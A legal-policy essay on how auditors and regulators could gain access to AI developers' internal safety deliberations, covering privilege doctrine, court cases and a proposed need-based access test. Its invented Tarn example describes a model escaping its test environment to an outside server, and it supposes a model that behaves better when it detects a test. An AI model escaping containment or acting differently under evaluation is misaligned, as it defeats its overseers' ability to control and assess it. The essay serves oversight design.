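The First Amendment offers more protection, at least to some organizations. In 1956 Alabama tried to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organization, from operating in the state and demanded its membership lists. The NAACP turned over other records but withheld the names of its ordinary members, and a state court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). It found that members identified earlier had lost jobs and received threats, and that the state had no need for the names that could justify the likely harm.

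In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit turned this into a test much like the one in *Nixon*. Couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, wanted the internal messages of the campaign that had supported it. The campaign first had to show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part or speaking freely. The couples then had to show that the messages were highly relevant, that their request was no broader than necessary, and that they couldn't get the information elsewhere. The couples didn't meet that burden, but the protection covered only private messages among the core group who had shaped the campaign's strategy, and the trial judge could decide who belonged to that group.

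*Perry* applies to private speakers and accepts the candor argument that Justice Blackmun rejected for universities, but it protects political association. A debate about whether to release a model is mostly about a product, and courts give commercial groups far less associational protection. OpenAI might be able to claim this protection for a memo on how to lobby against a safety bill, though campaigners would have a stronger claim. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, and asked for its communications about the bill.

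New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers, for information that included its donors' identities. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subpoena caused an injury even before any court enforced it, because it would deter donors. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands can chill association "even when those demands contemplate disclosure only to government officials", according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

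That sentence helps a developer because it recognizes that disclosure to officials can cause harm even if they keep the information confidential. But Gorsuch was writing about donors to a controversial cause, whom officials might identify and pressure, and his opinion relied on the NAACP case. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court also did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, and it sent the case back to the Third Circuit. Ropes & Gray, in *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026), expects the ruling to matter to universities, hospitals and others with sensitive donor or member records. A frontier developer's engineers are employees, so the company would have to explain why their messages about a training run resemble a donor list.

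### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer may fear punishment more than exposure, and Anthropic had reason to fear punishment in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, saying its training and testing showed that Claude wasn't safe for those uses.

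On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. That designation lets the government exclude a supplier that might, for example, spy on it or sabotage its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes.

The records of the California case show how easily a government can use a company's doubts against it. In a memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned whether it was proper to use its technology in an operation. He later explained that he was referring to one unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) points out that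 the government's record didn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, that the operation was legal, or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

The government also relied in court on an internal memo that Amodei sent to his staff on February 27. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". A news outlet published the memo on March 4, the day after the department completed its designation, so the memo can't have been one of the original reasons for it.

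Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", and that the speech substantially motivated those actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and Lin found that it couldn't. Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while officials gave it high security clearances and praised its work. Michael's memo attributed the increased risk mainly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Just after the designation, he told Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal.

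Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had exceeded its powers under the statute. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government would probably appeal.

But in the other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel voted 2 to 1 on September 25 to uphold the designation under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Katsas considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. The majority apparently attributed the designation to the company's position on contract terms and not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's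 "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, judges in the same dispute disagree on whether the government punished the company unlawfully.

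These cases don't prove that officials would misuse safety records they had demanded. Amodei's memo leaked, which no privilege would have prevented, and most of the dispute concerned what Anthropic had said in public. But the kind of question the executive asked the vendor is common in internal safety debates. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" in the field.

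A *Nixon*-style test would not remove this fear. A safety regulator might prove that it needs a memo, read it, and pass it to a department negotiating a contract with the company. Retaliation law addresses that misuse directly, but only after the damage is done, and the company has to prove a motive. If officials acted on a private memo instead of a public statement, the company might not know they had read it. A rule that barred other uses of the memo from the start would reassure its author more.

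### Laws that let the overseer in

Legislatures have written such rules for several industries. The table compares four of them.

| Field | What the law protects | What overrides it, and who decides | What use it bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety | Reports and analyses that hospitals and doctors prepare for an outside patient safety organization | For a criminal case, a judge reads the material privately and must find evidence of a crime that is material and not reasonably available elsewhere | Evidence in most lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings |
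| Cockpit voice recordings | Recordings held by federal accident investigators | A judge reviews the recording privately and must find that a party can't get a fair trial without it | Circulation outside the lawsuit; fines or license penalties by the aviation regulator |
| Bank examination | Examiners' reports and much of the bank's dealings with them | The agency decides first; a court can order release for good cause | Publication, even by the bank |
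| Inspection of audit firms | Documents prepared or received by the inspectors | Civil litigants can't override it; the inspectors can share material with certain other authorities | Evidence in court, unless the material comes out in a public proceeding |

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 contains a test that closely resembles the one in *Nixon*. In criminal cases, it allows disclosure only if a judge privately reviews the material and finds that it is material evidence with no reasonable alternative source. Congress wrote the Act for hospitals, many of them private companies, so such a test isn't limited to Presidents. The Act leaves the patient's original medical records available, much as the deliberative process privilege leaves facts available. It also bars hospitals from punishing employees who report errors in good faith.

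The Act's scope has been disputed, however. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that it didn't cover reports of medical errors that state law already required hospitals to keep. If legislators gave AI developers similar protection, they would need to say whether it covered documents that SB 53 or the EU's AI Act already requires.

The law on cockpit recordings fits the messages of September 20 better, because those recordings also capture people talking while something goes wrong. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board can listen to an entire recording without proving a need for any particular sentence. The board can't release the recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Congress also barred litigants in suits for damages from using the board's accident reports as evidence, but generally lets them use its investigators'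 factual findings.

Pilots accepted cockpit microphones under rules like these, though they had little choice. A similar law for AI incidents would let investigators read what OpenAI's staff wrote between the alert and the manual shutdown, but publish only what explained the delay. People harmed by the incident would lose some useful evidence, and a legislature would have to decide whether better investigations were worth that loss.

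Banks have even less privacy from their overseers. Examiners can routinely read a bank's internal papers without showing need, and in return everyone has to keep the results confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, but depositors could not have known because the findings were confidential until the Federal Reserve published them after the failure. An AI regulator with the same access and confidentiality rules could leave customers equally unaware of safety problems.

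The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 handles this problem better. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board publishes part of each inspection report but withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality controls. It publishes those criticisms only if the firm doesn't fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within a year. This gives the firm reason both to be frank with inspectors and to act on what they find.

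Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. They also recommend legal safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practices and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. The liability condition is sensible because, without it, a developer could move its most damaging discussions into the audit file and claim that nobody may use them.

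### What happens to legal advice shown to an auditor

Without such a statute, sharing can be risky. Most of the relevant law comes from financial auditing, starting with a Supreme Court case about an auditor's own papers. While examining the oil company Amerada Hess, the IRS demanded documents in which the company's auditor, Arthur Young, had estimated how much more tax the company might owe. An appeals court had created a new protection for such papers, modeled on *Hickman*.

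In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the justices unanimously rejected a work-product privilege for independent auditors' tax workpapers. Chief Justice Burger, who had written *Nixon* ten years earlier, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that a lawyer is a client's loyal representative, while an independent auditor has a "public responsibility" and owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors, its shareholders and the investing public. He also rejected a version of the candor argument, that companies would hide their doubts from auditors if the IRS could read the workpapers, because an auditor who suspects that a client is hiding something can refuse to approve its accounts.

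An AI auditor who interviews OpenAI's engineers shouldn't expect a privilege for her own notes and conclusions. Burger's answer about candor is weaker in her case because a public company needs an auditor's approval of its accounts, whereas a frontier developer can usually decline a safety audit and keep operating.

Dow Chemical's dispute with the IRS raised the question of whether a client's legal papers stay protected when its auditor holds them. Dow had shown its auditor, Deloitte, two documents that Deloitte said it needed before it could give Dow's accounts a clean opinion: a memo by an in-house lawyer and an accountant, and a tax opinion by outside lawyers. The government subpoenaed both from Deloitte, along with Deloitte's own draft memo about a meeting with Dow's lawyers.

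Sentelle explained that voluntarily showing a document to an outsider waives attorney-client privilege, because the privilege protects a confidential relationship. Work-product protection shields a party from its opponent in litigation, so disclosure waives it only if the recipient is an adversary or is likely to pass the material to one. Dow kept its protection for both documents because Deloitte wasn't going to oppose it in litigation over these taxes, and the accounting profession's code of conduct forbade Deloitte to reveal a client's confidences. Deloitte's memo might also contain the lawyers' protected thoughts, but the trial judge had to read it in private and decide whether the rest could be disclosed.

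Suppose that after September 20 OpenAI's lawyers had written one paper advising which authorities the company had to notify and another assessing its chances if the owner of the outside chatbot sued. If OpenAI voluntarily showed both to an AI auditor, it would probably lose the privilege for the notification advice, unless that was also prepared for litigation. It would have a good chance of keeping protection for the assessment. Most of the engineers' memos would be unaffected because they were never privileged. So a company that cites waiver as a reason to withhold all its safety debates exaggerates the problem.

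Because AI auditors have no long-established professional code like the one that protected Dow, keeping the protection would depend on the nondisclosure agreement. Sentelle recalled an earlier case in which the government's promise of confidentiality only "to the extent possible" was too weak. An agreement that let the auditor send its full file to regulators might fail for the same reason. A careful company would keep its lawyers' views of pending lawsuits out of any audit report that regulators might receive in full.

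The auditor's affiliation also matters. In 1997 the First Circuit held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had waived work-product protection by giving documents to the Defense Department's contract auditors, because the department was a potential opponent in a dispute over the costs being audited. A government institute that tests AI models could raise a similar problem if it belonged to an agency that might take the developer to court.

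Sharing the company's legal advice directly with a regulator is even riskier. Companies have argued for **selective waiver**, which would let them show a privileged document to an agency but withhold it from private plaintiffs. The Eighth Circuit accepted this in 1978, but nearly every other federal appeals court to consider it has rejected it. The D.C. Circuit said in 1981 that a client can't "pick and choose" among its opponents, and the Ninth Circuit rejected selective waiver in 2012 even where the government had promised confidentiality. A document given to a federal agency loses its protection, but under a 2008 evidence rule, the company normally keeps the privilege for other documents on the same subject unless it is using the disclosed one to mislead.

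Sharing a privileged document with outsiders usually waives the privilege, but Congress has made an exception for banks. A bank can give such a document to its federal supervisor and keep the privilege against everyone else. Legislators could include the same protection in an AI statute, and it would probably do more to get lawyers to cooperate with regulators than any balancing test.

Legal privilege would not settle the question in Europe, where the EU's highest court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged. European Commission officials had copied two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer during a 2003 inspection of Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros Chemicals in Britain. The court reasoned that a lawyer who depends on the company for a salary isn't independent enough, even if she belongs to a national bar. A developer that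 runs its safety reviews through its legal department to keep them from American litigants may therefore still have to show them to the EU's AI Office.

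## How would a need-based access test work at an AI developer?

American courts are unlikely to give developers a *Nixon*-style privilege on their own. But a legislature could enact one, or a developer and its auditor could write one into a contract. Whoever drafted it would have to settle matters that Chief Justice Burger mostly left to the trial judge, such as what each side must tell the other and how long the process may take.

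### Seven rules

The time limits in this draft are only suggestions.

1. Within five working days of a request, the developer hands over everything it doesn't claim is protected and lists each record it is withholding. Each entry gives the date, author, recipients and subject, and names the decision that the record fed into.
2. The presumption of protection covers only opinions, recommendations and debate that staff wrote before the decision. It doesn't cover test results, final decisions and their reasons, or facts that the developer can separate from the argument around them. Legal advice keeps whatever privilege it already has.
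3. To overcome the presumption, the requester shows that a particular group of records probably contains important evidence on a question it has authority to examine, and that it can't get this evidence elsewhere with reasonable effort.
4. If the requester succeeds, a neutral reviewer reads that group of records in private.
5. The reviewer releases the parts that bear on the need the requester described, and returns the rest under seal.
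6. The requester may use what it receives only for the audit or investigation and can't pass it on. Nobody can use it as evidence in a private lawsuit.
7. The reviewer rules within ten working days of the requester's showing. A developer that misses its own deadline loses the presumption for that request.

The party seeking access would have to show need under the test Judge Wald set out in *In re Sealed Case*, with the audit's question in place of the criminal investigation. The developer's log of withheld documents would have to be fuller than the White House's log in that case, whose descriptions Wald found too thin to be much help. That log gave the date, author, recipient and general nature of each of the 84 Espy documents, and the White House provided it only when the Independent Counsel asked, almost two months after the subpoena.

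A developer shouldn't be able to appeal until the reviewer has finished. People who object to a judge's private inspection normally can't appeal right away. The Supreme Court made an exception for Nixon because it thought it "unseemly" to make a President disobey a court just to appeal, a concern that doesn't apply to a company.

A contract could include nearly all of this if it also required the developer to produce records, but only a statute could keep those records out of other people's lawsuits.

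The scope of the auditor's assignment matters as much as the need test. In late 2025, Anthropic's safety policy called for an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI's policy did not commit the company to an audit of whether it followed its own framework. An auditor under Anthropic's terms could show a need for minutes proving that a required meeting took place, but would struggle to show a need for a record of what was argued there.

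### Who replaces the judge?

A private reviewer would need independence and authority similar to a judge's. Neither side pays a judge, and both must obey her rulings. A statute could make the reviewer's rulings binding and let a court enforce them. A contract could name the reviewer as an arbitrator, whose decisions American courts normally enforce.

Judges may not know enough to review a developer's messages. According to the D.C. Circuit (1977), a House subcommittee in the 1970s wanted to check how the Justice Department had edited its wiretapping memos. The subcommittee refused to leave this to a judge because it thought a court couldn't tell which details were important. A retired judge might likewise see nothing odd in an engineer dropping one item from a test plan. It would probably be better to have two reviewers, a lawyer who has ruled on privilege and an engineer who has worked on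 containment.

The parties might try to manage without a reviewer. Before ruling on the first Watergate tapes, the D.C. Circuit (1973) suggested that the President or his delegate go through them with his lawyer and the prosecutor, Archibald Cox. The two sides talked but couldn't agree. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over an auditor's access. Mediation would suit honest disagreements, but a mediator can't impose an answer, so a company that benefits from waiting could prolong the talks.

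The reviewer also shouldn't depend on developers' goodwill. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could leave the pilot without an announcement until it approved the use of its nonpublic information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR needs strong relationships with companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant.

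Those are reasonable choices for an evaluator that works by consent. But a reviewer who decides whether a company must release an embarrassing message should be free of that pressure. A statute could create a standing panel, assign its members to cases by lot, pay them from a levy on all large developers, and bar them from audit work.

Confidentiality is easier to arrange. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A review panel could take the same precautions.

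### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented, including the developer, Tarn.

On March 2 a model that Tarn is training escapes its test environment and reaches an outside server. Tarn pauses the run, installs a new network filter, tests it, and resumes training on March 13. Its safety policy allows a restart only after the containment team has confirmed the fix. Tarn's written decision states that the team did so and that the filter passed its tests. An auditor whose contract covers compliance with the policy asks for the 400 records of the episode:

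- 150 test results
- 180 messages and drafts, of which 100 concern the fix and the restart, 50 are drafts of Tarn's public statement, and 30 concern other matters that a keyword search picked up
- 40 minutes and decisions, of which 10 are final decisions with reasons and 30 are minutes of debates
- 30 items of genuine legal advice

Two of these records matter most, and the auditor doesn't yet know about either. A March 12 test result shows that the new filter failed in 3 of 40 attempts. In a March 8 message, an engineer tells her team lead that the test plan no longer includes the technique the model used to escape.

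Under a relevance rule, the auditor gets everything that bears on whether Tarn followed its policy, which is 340 records, including both important ones. Tarn keeps only the 30 stray messages and the legal advice. A US regulator with a civil investigative demand would have roughly the same access as the auditor.

Under the five-factor balance that courts use for agency papers, the auditor automatically gets the 150 test results and 10 final decisions, because nothing protected them. The reviewer then weighs the rest. The 100 messages about the fix and the 30 sets of minutes are highly relevant, and they show what staff believed better than any other record. The escape was serious, and Tarn's own conduct is in question. A reviewer would probably decide that these points outweigh the risk of making staff more timid. The drafts of the public statement add less, because the auditor can compare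 the published version with the test results. The auditor therefore gets 290 records, again including both important ones. A more cautious reviewer could reasonably release only the first 160 plus some factual extracts.

Under *Nixon*'s specific-need standard, the auditor first receives the same 160 records. It notices that the March 12 failures contradict the March 13 decision. It interviews the head of testing, who can't remember what managers were told but says the team discussed the failures in writing. The auditor can now identify 22 messages between the containment team and managers after the failed test, and the minutes of two meetings about the restart. These records are central to whether the team had confirmed the fix, and the auditor has tried other sources. The reviewer reads all 24 and releases the relevant parts of 16 messages and both sets of minutes, which brings the total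 to 178.

| Kind of record | Requested | Relevance only | Five-factor balance | Specific need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Messages and drafts | 180 | 150 | 100 | 16 |
| Minutes and decisions | 40 | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Legal advice | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 340 | 290 | 178 |

The released messages show that managers knew about the three failures and blamed faulty test equipment, perhaps correctly. But no outsider reads the March 8 message, because the auditor had no reason to ask about that day. The auditor reports that Tarn had a plausible reason to restart, without learning that the tests omitted the escape route.

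It is easy to construct an example in which the need test fails, so this one can't show how often that would happen. The example also assumes that people write the same things under every access rule. If the engineer had expected an outsider to read all relevant messages, she might have told her team lead in person instead of writing, and the outsider would have received 339 records under the relevance rule without the one that mattered.

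### Requests for unseen records

Tarn's auditor made the progress it did because a test result contradicted a decision. The Watergate prosecutors had meeting logs and witnesses. By the time Judge Sirica ruled on the 1974 subpoena, Nixon had also published parts of 20 of the conversations they wanted.

Requests without such help tend to fail. Besides the five tapes, the Senate's Watergate committee had subpoenaed all records of the involvement of 25 named people in alleged crimes related to the 1972 election. The trial judge canceled that subpoena as "too vague and conclusory to permit a meaningful response", according to the D.C. Circuit's *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities v. Richard M. Nixon* (1974), and the committee didn't appeal. The request a good auditor most wants to make may be a similar one, for everything staff wrote about containment.

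A criminal charge also makes clear which evidence is important. A company's claim can do the same for an auditor who is checking it, as with Tarn's claim that its team had confirmed the fix. But auditors also look for dangers that the company has made no claims about. Suppose Tarn's staff had noticed that the model behaved better whenever it detected a test, and had kept this to themselves. The auditor would have no claim to check and no incident to ask about, so it would struggle to show that any particular group of messages was important.

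### When staff opinions are the evidence

The draft protects opinions but not facts, and a judgment about a danger threshold may be both. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

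The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which meant anything below a 50 percent chance. Five initially answered something else. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

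Each of those answers is an employee's opinion given before the company decided, so a developer could call it deliberation. But the answers were also the main evidence for the decision, much as test scores would have been. If a developer could release the final tally and withhold the answers, an outsider would never learn that five people had first answered differently. The draft needs an exception requiring a developer that relies on staff opinions as evidence to produce them, without names if necessary, along with any later exchange that changed how the developer counted them.

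### Evidence of misconduct

Legislators might want to copy the misconduct exception from the agency privilege, so that protection ends when there is reason to suspect deception, but the grounds for suspicion may be in records the auditor can't see. If someone at Tarn removed the escape technique from the test plan to get a pass, the March 8 message is the best evidence of it, and the auditor would need that message to justify obtaining it.

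Courts have faced the same circular problem with the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court let judges read disputed papers in private if the party seeking them presents enough facts for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the papers may reveal a crime or fraud. That is a fairly modest requirement, and the party must show more to have the papers released.

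*Nixon* reverses the order in *Zolin*. Under Wald's reading, it is much harder to get a judge to look at presidential papers than to get the relevant parts released once she has looked. Putting the harder test first makes sense if even one outside reader can do harm. If the reader is bound to secrecy, the order in *Zolin* seems better, because the harder decision comes after somebody knows what the records contain.

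### The cost of waiting

The 1974 tapes case took 97 days from subpoena to ruling, even though the Supreme Court hurried and skipped the appeals court. The Espy dispute began with a subpoena in October 1994. The trial judge didn't rule until September 1996, and in 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the documents back to him for further review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, developers would release several models during a dispute as long as Espy's.

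Reviews can fall behind a company's newest models even when the company cooperates. METR began its official review of the survey evidence on March 6 and published the result on May 8 (METR, 2026). The review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had by then.

The draft's limits add up to 15 working days, plus the time an auditor needs to prepare its showing. That is fast for a legal process, but OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted only 11 days. An auditor who had asked for the messages on the first day would have received a ruling after training resumed. Legislators could forbid a restart until the developer has delivered its log, which would at least discourage the company from delaying. This rule would also give managers a reason to avoid classifying an event as a containment failure.

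A reviewer can also rule late, especially if the developer sends thousands of pages. The auditor should then be able to read the records in confidence until the ruling arrives, so that the developer gains nothing by overloading the reviewer.

### Logs, informants and samples

The invented message of March 8 can help test proposed repairs. Tarn's log would list it as a message from an engineer to her team lead with the subject "test plan". That entry is accurate but uninformative, though an alert auditor might still ask about it. In the Espy case, the White House also gave the trial judge a private cover sheet explaining the purpose of each document. A developer could give the reviewer similar explanations, and the reviewer could then correct misleading entries in the auditor's copy.

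A whistleblower could help more. If the engineer tells the auditor to ask about March 8, the auditor can be as specific as the Watergate prosecutors were. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees, and even bounties. But a precise request reveals that somebody talked, and on a small team the company could easily guess who. The auditor should therefore be able to explain its need to the reviewer without the company present, as the Independent Counsel did with the trial judge. It could also protect its source by asking for a week of messages instead of one day.

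Random sampling works without an informant. The best precedent is a House subcommittee's dispute with the Justice Department over memos about wiretaps that the FBI had placed without warrants, using AT&T's lines. The department offered edited memos, and the subcommittee wanted to check some against the originals. The department would show it 10 of the 217 foreign-intelligence memos and wanted the right to substitute others for the most sensitive ones. The subcommittee demanded a quarter of the 217.

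The D.C. Circuit let the subcommittee's staff pick 10 at random. The department could make a substitution only after persuading the trial judge in private that, among other things, its edited version was accurate and fair. If the sample revealed cheating, the court would reconsider how much the subcommittee needed to see.

A larger sample is much more likely to include a misleading record. Suppose K of N records are misleading and a reader draws n at random. The chance of missing every misleading record is the number of ways to choose n records from the other N − K, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all N. If the department had misdescribed 11 of the 217 memos, a reader who sampled 10 would have had about a 41 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 11. Sampling 54, about a quarter of the memos, would have raised that chance to 96 percent.

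At Tarn, the specific need rule leaves 192 records withheld, not counting legal advice. An auditor who samples 20 of them has about a 10 percent chance of drawing the March 8 message. If ten messages had been about the change to the test plan, the chance of drawing at least one would be about 68 percent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect a repeated practice than a single incident.

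### Reading first, proving need later

An auditor would be most likely to find the message if allowed to read everything in confidence without first proving a need for any of it. Archivists screened Nixon's papers this way. Nixon still had some protection, because regulations required the government to notify him before each authorized access and to let him or his lawyer attend.

The Supreme Court noted that archivists had an unblemished record of discretion and that little of earlier Presidents' papers remained restricted, with less than half a percent restricted in Franklin Roosevelt's library. This suggests that most deliberations become harmless with time, and that a presumption covering all of them protects more than it needs to. But those papers were years old, and a developer's rivals could still use messages from last week.

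At Tarn, two named members of the audit team could read all 370 records other than legal advice at the company's office, but could not take anything away. They would have to show need only if they wanted to copy, quote or share a record, and by then they would know what they needed. Gomez and colleagues describe similar precautions for a company's internal auditors, including clean rooms (isolated spaces for viewing sensitive files) and access that expires.

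Giving auditors regular access solves the problem of having to specify records they haven't seen, but staff would have to accept that an outsider will routinely read their doubts. The auditors also can't forget what they read, so they need a permitted way to report any unrelated danger they find. Otherwise, the confidentiality rule will require them to keep quiet about it.

Another fix would make the developer justify each refusal before the auditor has to show anything. The trial judge in the Senate committee's case tried something similar when he asked Nixon to explain which parts of the five tapes should stay secret and why. Nixon wouldn't, so the judge rejected his claim of confidentiality. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that the President did not have to explain until the committee had shown its need.

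A rule that begins with the developer's explanation is no longer the *Nixon* test, though it may be a better one for audits because only the developer knows what the records contain. Tarn would have to tell the reviewer truthfully what harm would follow if the auditor read the message of March 8. The company might submit the same paragraph about candor 192 times, so the reviewer should treat a stock explanation as if none had been given.

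An auditor can also respond to a refusal in its report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, an idea they take from financial auditing. Such inferences put pressure only on a company that needs the auditor's approval.

### When to keep the need test

The best reason to keep a need test is that some readers can use what they learn to harm the company. A regulator may be able to fine it, or may belong to a government in a contract dispute with it. A demand for every message in which staff expressed doubts would give such readers many more remarks like the one the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

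Under a need test, the regulator would have to name the decision it was examining and explain to a neutral reviewer why test results and logs weren't enough. This would delay an honest regulator and perhaps keep some evidence from it, but it would also require a regulator that wanted to punish the company to give a reason the reviewer believed.

The argument is even stronger for publication, which seems to have made newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee more guarded. It seems fair to require proof that an engineer's message matters to a public question, and that a summary wouldn't be enough, before anyone publishes it under her name.

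A need test may also be the most that a developer will accept in a contract, and it could still improve on what auditors get now. METR knew from Anthropic's publications that five employees had first given different answers. It could probably have satisfied Wald's test by identifying the follow-up exchanges, showing that they bore directly on the company's main evidence, and pointing out that Anthropic had the originals. With a need clause in its agreement, METR might have read the exchanges themselves instead of summaries. The actual agreement let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use that power, and METR wants to drop it from future reviews.

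METR could have made such a precise request only because Anthropic had disclosed the five answers. A developer that expected such requests might publish less about how it reached its conclusions. A contract with a need clause should therefore also require the developer to disclose the method and original results of any survey it relies on.
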